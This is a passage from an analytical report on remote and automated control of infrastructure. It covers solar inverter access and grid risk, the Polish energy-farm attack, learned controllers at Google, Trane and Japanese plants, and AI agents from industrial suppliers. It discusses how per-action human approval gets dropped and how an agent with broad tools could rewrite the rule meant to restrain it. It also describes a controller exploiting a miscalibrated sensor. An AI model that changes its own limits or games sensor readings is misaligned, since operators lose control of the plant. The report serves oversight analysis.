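| SMA | 30 GW | 21 GW |
| SolarEdge | 25 GW | 18 GW |
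| GoodWe | 17 GW | 12 GW |
| Fronius | 17 GW | 12 GW |

DNV counts seven manufacturers that can reach more than 10 gigawatts and 13 that can reach more than 5. Its published shipment figures, which are rounded, give six and 12, but the difference hardly affects the comparison with the grid's reserves.

The European grid keeps about 3 gigawatts in reserve to cover a sudden loss of generation. In 2023 it lost nearly that much, 2.66 gigawatts, when two French nuclear plants tripped together. The frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which grid operators automatically cut off some customers. DNV estimates that a sudden loss of more than 10 gigawatts would probably set off a chain of further failures, but says more research is needed to find a more exact threshold.

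The manufacturers' totals overstate what they could switch off. They include inverters at large solar farms, which manufacturers usually can't access directly. About 65 percent of Europe's solar capacity is on roofs, so if Huawei's sales match that average, it could switch off about 52 gigawatts of capacity rather than 80. The totals also measure capacity rather than actual output, which drops to zero at night. Switching off Huawei's 52 gigawatts would remove 3 gigawatts of output if the inverters were running at only 6 percent of capacity, which could happen on a dull day. A manufacturer able to switch off 5 gigawatts of capacity would need its inverters to be running at 60 percent, which takes strong sun across much of the continent.

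DNV's simulations suggest that the grid copes well with lost generation but that sudden voltage changes could make other equipment disconnect. DNV kept the detailed results confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. Experts interviewed for DW's *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (2026) thought a Europe-wide blackout through Chinese inverters unlikely but regional disruption possible, which seems a fair reading of the public evidence. The stakes will rise, though, since SolarPower Europe expects the EU to have 816 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, more than double what all of Europe had in 2024.

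### Security flaws and disabled inverters

The solar industry had few known attacks up to October 2024, and none caused a blackout. In one case, a pro-Russian group published login details for 22 solar sites in Lithuania but did nothing further with them. In another, Romanian owners changed mandatory settings on their own inverters in 2023 to sell more power. This left the utility unable to reduce their output when the voltage was too high.

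The security company Forescout examined products from six leading manufacturers for *SUN:DOWN* (2025) and found 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three of them, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some would have let an intruder take control of customers' inverters. The three manufacturers have since fixed these 46 vulnerabilities, according to Techworm. Forescout also catalogued 93 older flaws in solar equipment and rated 80 percent of them high or critical. The study shows that intruders could have gained the same level of access as a manufacturer, but it does not show that anyone did.

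In November 2024 some American owners' inverters stopped working and showed an error message. The Chinese company Deye made them and also supplies hardware and software for inverters sold under the American brand Sol-Ark. Accounts of the cause conflict. Deye told heise online that "a few inverters" had displayed a message and that it had not remotely controlled or affected them. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered affected owners replacements at a reduced price. It also reports that only Deye inverters without an internet connection would keep working.

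The messages referred to exclusivity agreements, according to EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor with an obvious interest in the story. A dispute over who could sell Deye's products in the United States is therefore a plausible cause. It is still unclear whether Deye sent a command or the inverters followed a restriction already in their software. Either way, owners lost the use of equipment they had paid for, apparently because of an agreement between other companies.

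### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. Local grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

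The attackers also targeted two plants that produce both heat and electricity. Security software blocked the attack at the larger one, which heats the homes of almost half a million customers. At the smaller one, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heating. CERT Polska disclosed the attack on the smaller plant only in August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

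CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

This attack hit the substations that connect the farms to the grid, though people often cite it in discussions of inverters. CERT Polska does not describe any use of an inverter manufacturer's cloud. The attack is better evidence about motive than about inverters, because it shows that a capable group was willing to destroy energy equipment in an EU country. It also shows how much work it takes to attack farms one site at a time. An intruder with a large manufacturer's access could reach far more capacity than those 30 sites had.

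### Claims of hidden communication parts

In 2025 Reuters reported that some Chinese inverters contained undocumented communication devices. Its sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many products contained them (PV Tech, *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe*), so nobody else can check the claim.

DNV's testers have looked for deliberate back doors in inverters and found no direct evidence of any. They found that manufacturers commonly add a second means of communication, such as a cellular module, to make support more reliable, and may not document it well. An inspector who found such a part could reasonably mistake poor documentation for sabotage, though an intruder could still misuse the part.

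The claim about hidden cellular modules matters more for judging restrictions than for estimating how many manufacturers have remote control. The documented cloud link already gives manufacturers that control, but an owner who blocks the link would leave a hidden module working.

### Restrictions on foreign suppliers

Lithuania was the first of the three to act. In November 2024 its parliament voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to keep Chinese companies from remotely accessing the controls of solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts, according to LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm systems* (2024). The law applies to companies from any country that Lithuania's security strategy lists as a threat. They may not have access that lets them change a plant's output or turn it on or off, according to the European Solar Manufacturing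 Council (ESMC), which represents European manufacturers.

Lithuania considered banning the equipment but limited access to it instead, according to pv Europe. Owners can still buy Chinese inverters if another company handles remote maintenance and updates. The rule has applied to new plants since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026. Grid operators can now cut off plants that do not comply, according to *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026), though it is unclear how many have complied. The rule covers plants above 100 kilowatts, which includes more than 1,000 solar and wind farms but leaves out ordinary homes, where manufacturers most often have direct control. The North American grid standards also leave out equipment below their size thresholds.

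The EU has no comparable limit on remote access. In April 2025, SolarPower Europe recommended letting companies control large groups of small systems only from places with security equivalent to the EU's. The group's chair was still waiting for a decision when interviewed about the year ahead for PV Tech's *Solar cybersecurity goes 'mainstream'*. The Cyber Resilience Act will require safer products, but DNV points out that it puts inverters in the default class, which requires no outside audit.

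The European Commission has instead restricted its funding. Guidance from April 2026 bars EU-funded projects from using inverters from "high-risk" countries, starting in November 2026 for projects connected to the grid. Analysts quoted in S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) expect this to affect about 20 percent of projects, mostly large ones. European inverters might cost 10 to 20 percent more, but they are a small part of a project's total cost, so the policy seems affordable. However, it mostly affects large farms, where manufacturers already have the least direct access.

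On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) stopped authorising new models of foreign-made inverters, citing a government finding that foreign firms could turn them off. In August the FCC narrowed the rule to grid-connected inverters that can communicate, and exempted those that qualify for a domestic manufacturing tax credit. Companies can still import and sell previously approved models, and owners can keep using them, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026). A waiver lets approved models keep receiving protective software updates until January 2029, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). The waiver lets manufacturers fix security flaws, but it also preserves their ability to change the software in a whole fleet.

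| Measure | Effect on new equipment | Effect on access already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania's law | Bars remote control by listed countries' companies above 100 kilowatts | Same limit since May 2026 |
| EU funding guidance | Bars inverters from high-risk countries in EU-funded projects | None |
| US authorisation rule | Blocks most new foreign-made models that can communicate | None |

None of these measures aims to end remote control of solar power, which grid operators increasingly need. On a sunny day with low demand, solar output can push the voltage too high. A German law from February 2025 requires systems above 100 kilowatts to be remotely controllable so that operators can reduce their output. In South Australia, the local network company requires installers to connect rooftop systems through a communications gateway that the company owns.

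## Machine-learning controllers in data centres and process plants

Pumps and inverters usually get their commands from a person or a program with fixed rules. A learned controller instead chooses settings using patterns it has found in data, and no engineer has written out what it will do in each situation. Owners have tried such controllers on cooling equipment, chemical plants and refineries, mostly before AI agents existed. The owners' decisions are the first direct evidence of how AI moves from advising to acting. In the two best-documented cases, at Google and at a Japanese chemical plant, staff first carried out the software's suggestions by hand. The owner let the software act alone after about six months at the chemical plant and a little over a year at Google.

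### Google's data centres

Data centres use pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) to remove heat from their computers. The best setting for one machine depends on how the others are set. For example, running the cooling towers harder uses more power but reduces the load on the chillers.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory stage, in which an AI system recommended settings and operators vetted them and applied them themselves. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break operating limits. In a live test, the system cut the energy used for cooling by up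 to 40 percent.

Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the software was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes it collected readings, predicted the energy use of many combinations of settings, and sent the settings it chose from Google's cloud to the local control system. This announcement came 25 months after the first, but its graph of performance under direct control starts in September 2017, so direct control probably began closer to 14 months after the first announcement.

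Google said it dropped the human step because operators found that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to implement, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. A system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. If an operator needed one minute to check and enter each decision, that would take nearly five hours a day.

Google kept eight safeguards. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. Google also monitors the system continuously and keeps the cloud and the plant in constant communication. If the software breaks a limit, control passes automatically and smoothly to a neutral state, with ordinary rule-based control as the backup.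 Operators can override the software at any time. Because the commands come over an indirect connection, the local check is especially useful for limiting the harm that a fault in the cloud could do.

Under direct control, efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent better after nine months. These figures are Google's own, and they are hard to compare with the 40 percent from 2016 because Google used a different measure and restricted the software to a narrower range of settings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings from AI cooling may be a poor guide to savings at other data centres.

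Experts disagree about whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a higher score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, while *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) does. The system has the same level of access either way. It is also unclear how many of Google's data centres still run this way.

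### Commercial buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues adapted Google's method for two sites managed by Trane, a building-systems company. One was a university's chiller plant, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

At one site, the controller had 12 outputs, each with a fixed range. For example, it could set each chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52°F and run one, two or three cooling towers. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 limits on its actions. It then predicted how each combination would affect energy use and sensor readings, and discarded those likely to break any of 24 limits on the readings. It usually picked the remaining option with the lowest predicted energy use. About 5 percent of the time it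 tried a promising but uncertain option, to collect data on its effects.

The controller could guarantee that it would keep to the limits on its own actions, but not to those on sensor readings, because staying within those depended on its predictions and on things like the weather. The building's operator therefore had to flip a switch before the controller could act. Control returned to the ordinary system automatically if the controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Either company could also turn the controller off, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to restart it.

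Luo and colleagues call the controller's outputs "recommendations", but once the switch was on, the building system accepted them without human approval. A forecaster who relied on the word "recommendations" would therefore place the controller two access levels too low.

In trials of three months each, the learned controller and Trane's usual one ran on alternate days. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the complex. Some things went wrong along the way:

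- Some limits contradicted each other, which left the controller with no permitted action. Building managers had never had to write their limits down so precisely.
- Some sensors were stuck on one value or used different units from the limits.
- An early model ignored the effect of its own actions, because the ordinary controller had rarely varied its settings and the training data contained few examples of what happened when they changed.

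The controller also learned to work around a badly calibrated sensor. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, but one chiller's sensor read two degrees too high, so the controller safely saved energy by setting that chiller to 47°F, which still met the limit. If the supply sensor had been reading two degrees too low instead, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm while the reading stayed within the limit.

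*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that these were two experiments, not a lasting rollout. In another trial, in 2020, learned controllers took over the heating and cooling of a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in Northern Europe, according to the 2024 review. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, with energy savings of 14 to 21 percent, without breaking any limits.

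### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by JSR, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Its distillation column separates butadiene from other substances with similar boiling points. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Sudden changes in the weather upset the balance, and JSR had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional methods.

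JSR and Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, started the project in August 2020. They trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the plant, then checked its choices against past and live data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the control system, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored.

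The controller moved the valves itself for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that all the product met its quality standards. Operators were nervous at first because the controller moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recounts that several operators phoned a colleague to ask if they could stop it, but they never took over.

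The business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022 and formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller cut steam use by 40 percent compared with manual control. By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Every account of this project comes from the supplier, its customer or the sponsored article, so a minor failure might never have become public.

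The controller had narrow authority, but it set valve positions directly, whereas Google's and Trane's controllers mostly set targets for ordinary controllers to follow. Sakura said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier." Fixed rules limited what it could do, and the plant kept its alarms, emergency shutdown, fire protection and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met.

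Operators at Yokkaichi can still turn the controller off, but their fallback is weaker than Google's. They would have to adjust the two valves themselves every 15 minutes, whereas Google's data centres return to automatic rules. ENEOS Materials gave the retirement of experienced staff as one of the challenges behind the project, so the longer the controller runs, the fewer people may be left who know how to adjust the valves.

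### Refineries

ENEOS, the parent group's oil company, uses a different system at its Kawasaki refinery, which it developed with the AI company Preferred Networks. After a two-day trial in 2021, the system began running a butadiene unit continuously in January 2023, adjusting nine valves, according to Preferred Networks (2023). In January 2024 the two companies extended it to a crude oil distillation unit, where it monitors 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves (Preferred Networks, 2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also cites a shortage of experienced operators. The Yokkaichi and Kawasaki systems come from different suppliers, but both plants belong to the same group, so they are not fully independent cases.

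American refineries may have gone further, but most of the evidence comes from one supplier, Imubit. It says that seven of the ten largest US refiners trust it and that it operates over 90 "closed-loop" applications worldwide, in which software sends changes to the plant with no person in between. It advertises gains of up to 25 to 50 cents a barrel, which would be worth $9 million to $18 million a year to a refinery processing 100,000 barrels a day.

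One refinery can have several applications, so the number of sites may be smaller than the number of applications. The Big West refinery uses Imubit's system across its whole site, according to the trade magazine PTQ (2025), and one application there controls two settings on a single column. If the average customer site had three applications, 90 applications would mean about 30 sites. Announcements are even weaker evidence. Digital Refining's *Preem selects closed Loop AIO technology from Imubit* (2025) reports that the Swedish refiner Preem chose the technology in February 2025, but this does not show that Preem is running it.

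### Dates, access levels and the number of sites

| Deployment | Advised a person | Acted alone | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | By July 2016 | From about September 2017 | Cooling settings |
| Northern European building | Unclear | 2020 | Heating and cooling settings |
| Two Trane sites | Unclear | Three-month trials, at least one in 2021 | 12 settings at one site |
| Yokkaichi chemical plant | About six months before direct control | From January 2022, still in use in 2026 | 2 valves |
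| Kawasaki butadiene unit | Unclear | Two days in 2021, continuously from January 2023 | 9 valves |
| Kawasaki crude oil unit | Unclear | From January 2024 | 13 valves |
| Zhan et al.'s data centre | Unclear | 2,000 hours of trials, published 2025 | Air-cooling settings |
| Big West refinery | Unclear | By 2025 | 2 settings on one column |

If "several" Google data centres means at least two, these deployments cover at least nine sites where learned software has acted without a person approving each action. About half were trials. The true number is certainly higher if Imubit's figure is even roughly right. Owners also have reasons to keep quiet. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that the few data centre operators with experience of specialised AI are slow to share results because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

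Nine sites, or even a few hundred, would be a tiny share of the world's plants and data centres. In the same survey, 31 percent of about 600 operators said they would allow a properly trained AI system to control equipment settings within fixed ranges, down from 35 percent in 2025. This measures willingness, so the share that actually does it is probably lower. Ten years after Google's first announcement, most operators still did not say they would allow this. Jacquie Davis, an Uptime analyst quoted by Dubie, took the result to mean that many are "nowhere near" handing over a lot of control tasks.

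Their caution is easier to understand when the possible savings are compared with the cost of an outage. The average data centre in the survey uses 0.52 watts on cooling and other overhead for every watt its computers use. In a hypothetical data centre with 10 megawatts of computers, that overhead would be 5.2 megawatts. If cooling accounts for half of it and a learned controller cuts cooling energy by 10 percent, the owner saves about $180,000 a year at $80 per megawatt-hour, before paying for the controller. A single $1 million outage would cancel more than five years of savings. Of the 77 operators who put a cost on a significant outage, 19 percent said their worst one had cost more than $1 million.

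The size of the saving also doesn't explain why Google went first, because Google had less to gain per computer than most owners. Its data centres were already unusually efficient in 2016, and their overhead is now only 0.09 watts per watt of computing (Google). But Google had its own AI laboratory and could spread the development cost over many sites.

### Why owners dropped approval and kept the limits

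Google and the Yokkaichi plant both moved their software directly from advising operators to acting alone. Neither account mentions the obvious intermediate step, in which the software sends commands once an operator approves them. They probably skipped it because it would have saved little work. An operator who has to consider a new setting every five or fifteen minutes still has to stay at the screen, whether they then type in a number or press a button.

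The other safeguards take much less work to keep running. Luo and colleagues spent a lot of time working out the limits with Trane, but once a limit is right it needs little daily attention. Interlocks and emergency shutdown were already in place at Yokkaichi. Google accepted smaller savings in exchange for the safety of narrower limits, but these limits don't take up operators' time. For AI agents, this suggests that approval of each action will be the first safeguard to be dropped wherever decisions are frequent. It should last longer for rare decisions, such as shutting down a unit for maintenance.

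Owners may also have kept these safeguards because they would bear much of the loss themselves. An overheated data centre or a batch of bad butadiene costs the owner money. In the owner's decision rule, L(own) is large compared with L(others), at least for ordinary faults. The reverse is true for a small water utility.

None of these accounts describes an accident, or an owner permanently withdrawing a learned controller after a failure. This is mildly reassuring about the technology, but it is weak evidence of how often owners withdraw access, because companies rarely publicise projects they abandon.

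### Fixed outputs and open-ended tools

Learned controllers are of limited use as a comparison for AI agents, mainly because they can do only a few things. The Yokkaichi controller moves two valves. The Trane controller had more freedom, but engineers could still list its 12 outputs, set a range for each and reject any command outside it. The model could not send an email, install software or rewrite its own limits, however badly it performed.

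An AI agent's tools can be much more general. An agent that can edit a PLC's program could change the rule meant to restrain it. An agent can also combine individually harmless steps into a harmful sequence, so checking each command against a range may not be enough. These differences come more from the tools than from the language model. If an owner gave an agent access to only the same 12 settings, with the same local checks, the record of learned controllers would be a fairly good guide.

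The Uptime survey suggests that owners care about this distinction. Thirty-one percent would let AI adjust settings within fixed ranges, but only 16 percent would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. A forecaster who used the first figure for an agent with broad powers would probably overestimate owners' willingness by a factor of about two.

The cost of setting up each site has the opposite effect. The Yokkaichi project took 17 months to reach direct control of two valves. Luo and colleagues concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would work without major changes, and they named the engineering needed at every new building as an obstacle to wider use. An agent that can read a plant's manuals and needs little training on site could remove much of that expense and make AI control affordable for owners who would never have commissioned a learned controller.

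## Language-model agents in industrial plants

Siemens, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Honeywell, four of the largest suppliers of industrial control equipment, all released or announced AI agents in 2026. The products already on sale either write control programs for an engineer to approve or advise building operators. Agents that act on a running process have so far appeared only in demonstrations and at least one live trial, at a petrochemical complex. There is still little public evidence of owners letting a language model act alone.

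### How a model reaches a controller

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to operate a pump. That software, called a connector, gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the values it accepts. For the town's pump, one tool might return the water level and another might set the depth at which the pump starts. The model picks a tool and fills in a value, such as five metres. The connector checks the request, translates it into a protocol the PLC uses, and returns the PLC's reply to the model as text.

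Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024 to let the same tools work with different models. MCP has begun to appear in industrial products. In November Siemens (2026) presented a 3D-printing production cell that uses AI agents, and the trade site Automation World lists "MCP integration" among the announcement's topics.

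An owner can set any of the four access levels in the connector. If the connector's tool list contains only the tool for reading the water level, the agent can read and advise. Adding the tool for setting the starting depth gives the agent write access, and the connector can hold each request until the operator approves it. Without that hold, the agent acts alone. The model and the PLC can be identical in all four cases, so a forecaster can't infer an agent's access level from the model a plant uses.

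An agent's freedom also depends on how each tool is designed. If a tool accepts only depths between three and five metres, the agent has about as little freedom as the Yokkaichi controller had with its two valves. A tool that loads a new program into the PLC gives the agent control of almost everything the PLC does. A limit like the depth range works only if the agent has no other path to the PLC.

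Language models can take seconds to answer, which is too slow for equipment that must react in milliseconds. Suppliers therefore usually put agents above the PLC and keep them out of the fast control loop. Schneider Electric (2026), for example, describes a design with Amazon's cloud division that links operational data to factory-floor control but keeps time-critical processing on site.

### Agents that write control programs

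Siemens has sold its Eigen Engineering Agent for factory automation since April 2026. In November it released a version for PCS 7, a control system common in chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas plants. Engineers setting up such a plant start with spreadsheets that describe thousands of sensors, valves and pumps, and copying these descriptions into the control system by hand can take weeks or months. The agent chooses a template for each device, fills in details such as alarm limits, checks the result against the spreadsheet and flags missing connections. It can also explain existing logic, such as how a temperature signal reaches the shutdown system. Siemens estimates the agent could save 20 to 60 percent of the time on some tasks. The chemical company BASF is among the first to test it.

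The factory version writes and tests PLC code, configures motor drives and helps build operator screens. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* presents it as AI that "stops advising and starts doing". But the PCS 7 version works only in the engineering software and has no direct access to the running plant. It acts on the control program after approval, and engineers decide which changes go into production.

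That is safer than letting an agent move valves, because an engineer and a set of tests check the agent's work before it reaches the equipment. But a mistake they miss could last much longer. A wrong valve position usually shows up in the readings within minutes, while a faulty interlock may go unnoticed until the emergency it was meant for.

The protection therefore depends on how carefully engineers review the agent's work. If a project has 3,000 devices, reviewing each for two minutes takes 100 hours. A company that bought the agent to save time may be tempted to check only a sample.

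Rockwell, whose Allen-Bradley controllers intruders targeted in 2026, has announced a similar product called FactoryTalk Conductor. According to *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* (Lagonsin, 2026), an engineer types a request in ordinary language and the platform links the agents and software needed to carry it out. These include Rockwell's tools for programming controllers, simulating machines and designing operator screens. Customers can build their own agents and connect a model of their choice, so Rockwell will not determine everything the agents can do.

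On 3 December, Rockwell and the chip maker Nvidia demonstrated an agent that writes PLC code on local hardware, without sending plant data or code to an outside cloud. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) reports that Conductor should go on sale in the first quarter of 2027. Offline agents could work even at plants isolated by one-way data devices.

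### Agents that advise on or run a live process

Honeywell's Forge Cognition, launched in October, puts agents on top of the systems that heat, cool, secure and power buildings. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but Honeywell has not switched on the autonomous one. Suresh Venkatarayalu, the company's chief technology officer, expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years, after which customers will decide when to switch to autonomous mode (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*).

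On that schedule, the first buildings would run autonomously between late 2028 and late 2029. Google took a little over a year to go from advice to direct control, and the Yokkaichi plant took about six months. A longer wait makes sense for a product that Honeywell will sell to many owners who know little about how it works. But the schedule is only an executive's guess, and a competitor could shorten the wait by offering autonomy sooner.

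Honeywell tested the product at a 750,000-square-foot Nvidia headquarters building with about 900 pieces of equipment. In the building's security system, 90 to 95 percent of alarms were false, and eight or nine people per shift cleared them. Honeywell trained a model to separate real alarms from false ones and reports up to 90 percent fewer unnecessary alerts from the building management system. The agents also identified possible energy savings of about 10 percent, which the building has not yet achieved. Nvidia is not an independent customer, because it also supplies technology for the product.

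An agent that sorts alarms only gives advice, but it affects which alarms operators see. Suppose a building has 1,000 alarms a day and 50 are real. If the agent wrongly dismisses 2 percent of the real ones, operators could miss one real alarm a day, even though the agent never sends a command. Operators can open each alarm and mark whether they agree with the agent, but checking every one would bring back the work they wanted to avoid.

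In June, Honeywell demonstrated Experion Cognition, a control-room platform, at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, run by Borouge International. The platform's agents make recommendations and automated decisions, and act on the operator's behalf when something abnormal happens. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept, after which Borouge plans further demonstrations and will assess whether to expand. Jim Masso, who runs Honeywell's process automation business, nevertheless said that the platform "brings autonomous control rooms into production". It is unclear whether operators approved each action, or how much of the system is a language model. Honeywell launched another industrial AI platform, Forge Plant Cognition, on 26 October, according to dpa-AFX's *Honeywell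 Launches Forge Plant Cognition* (2026).

Schneider Electric, with Nvidia and the computer maker HPE, introduced three kinds of agent in October, for equipment monitoring, cybersecurity and energy use. Each can recommend an action or carry it out, then check whether it worked. *Schneider, NVIDIA, HPE Ink AL Collaboration Pact* (gHale, 2026) gives the pulp and paper producer CMPC Chile as a practical example, but CMPC has not yet introduced the agents. It has used Schneider's ordinary monitoring software for three years.

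Schneider has also worked with Microsoft on agents that help design, program and operate plants, according to Schneider Electric's *KI-agenter tar steget inn på fabrikkgulvet* (2026), a paid article in Norwegian. In November Schneider Electric (2026) advertised automation software that connects data and AI "directly to control". This shows that Schneider wants to sell ways to connect AI to plant equipment, but not how many customers have connected it.

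| Product | Access level | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent | Acts after approval, on control programs only | On sale |
| Rockwell FactoryTalk Conductor | Works on control programs and simulations; approval steps unclear | Announced, due on sale in early 2027 |
| Honeywell Forge Cognition | Advises a person; autonomous mode switched off | Launched after a test in one building |
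| Honeywell Experion Cognition | Acts, with or without approval | Live proof of concept at one complex |
| Schneider's three agents | Advise or act | Initial demonstration |

A vendor's announcement that an agent can act is weak evidence that plant owners let it act. In the clearest case, Honeywell announced at launch that its Forge Cognition agents can "autonomously coordinate actions", but the company's chief technology officer says that nobody can use that mode yet.

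### Why plants want agents, and how many have them

Vimal Kapur, Honeywell's chief executive, argues that refineries, hospitals and data centres now produce more exceptions than people can keep up with (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). Honeywell also expects agents to help less experienced operators as older ones retire. Staff shortages were an important reason for connecting remote pumps and for installing the learned controllers at Yokkaichi, so this argument will probably persuade some owners.

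The possible savings are much larger than those from a modem on a pump. Nofal (2026), in an Arabic-language interview for CNN Business, reports Honeywell's early estimate that a new AI platform could bring a refinery more than $60 million a year at full capacity. Even if this is right, it overstates the incentive to grant write access, because the owner should count only the extra saving from letting an agent act instead of having operators carry out its advice. If advice alone captured $50 million of the $60 million, S in the owner's decision rule would be $10 million.

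The available adoption figures mostly measure something other than agents controlling equipment.

| Source | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell's 2026 manufacturing report, cited by Lagonsin | Not given | Share of manufacturing operations that are "AI-augmented" | One-third |
| Siemens, undated | Users of its engineering agent | Number of companies | Over 100, in 19 countries |
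| Siemens, November 2026 | Buyers of its engineering agent | Growth in paid licences, July to October | More than tripled |
| Uptime Institute, 2025 and 2026 | About 600 data centre operators in 2026 | Would allow a trained AI system to control equipment settings | 35 percent, then 31 percent |

"AI-augmented" could describe a camera that looks for cracked bottles, software that predicts a bearing failure or an agent that changes a set point. Rockwell's one-third is therefore at best an upper limit on the share of operations where AI can change a process, and the true share is probably far lower. Some AI use is purely advisory. At Rockwell's own site in Singapore, for example, technicians use an assistant trained on manuals, factory data and their colleagues' knowledge (Lim, 2026, *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how*).

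The Siemens licence figures are better evidence of demand, because customers are paying. The number of licences tripled in three months, which is very fast, but Siemens doesn't say how many it started with, and these customers are buying help with programming. The Uptime survey does cover control, but it measures only data centre operators' willingness to allow it.

National comparisons don't help much either. Automation World's *Schneider Electric Data Shows U.S. CPG Manufacturers Lead Global AI Adoption* (2026) reports that American makers of consumer goods and medicines are adopting AI faster than their foreign peers, but that ranking doesn't show what the AI is allowed to do in their factories.

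### Lee's warning about monitoring

Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, argues that owners are adopting AI faster than they are improving their ability to see what happens in their plants. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026), he writes that factories, power grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some owners are exploring agents for mines and for wind, solar and battery farms. Boards and investors want fast results, which leaves less time for testing and for checking new suppliers.

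One of the two kinds of failure Lee worries about is that an AI supplier collapses and its software or data suddenly disappears, leaving a plant whose staff no longer know how to run it without them. The wind farms that lost Nordex's remote connections in 2022 kept running, but a plant that relied on an agent for every adjustment might not.

When something goes wrong at a plant, nobody may be able to tell whether the cause was an attack, a malfunction or a decision by the AI. Suppose a town's pump stops at night. If the utility keeps records of the commands sent to the pump's programmable logic controller (PLC), it can check whether the agent stopped the pump. Without those records, the operator can restart the pump but cannot know whether it is safe to leave the agent in charge.

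Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so Lee has a commercial reason to recommend it. His main statistic is that organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Companies that pay for good monitoring probably also have more security staff and better backups, so monitoring alone may not explain the gap. Lee gives no count of plants that have put AI in the control loop. His case for keeping records still seems right, and it doesn't depend on that count or on the ransomware figures.

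### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025 nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in critical infrastructure, though owners can also apply it to older statistical and rule-based software. The agencies organise their advice under four principles:

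- Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training staff need.
- Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established technology would do.
- Set up governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and audits.
- Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

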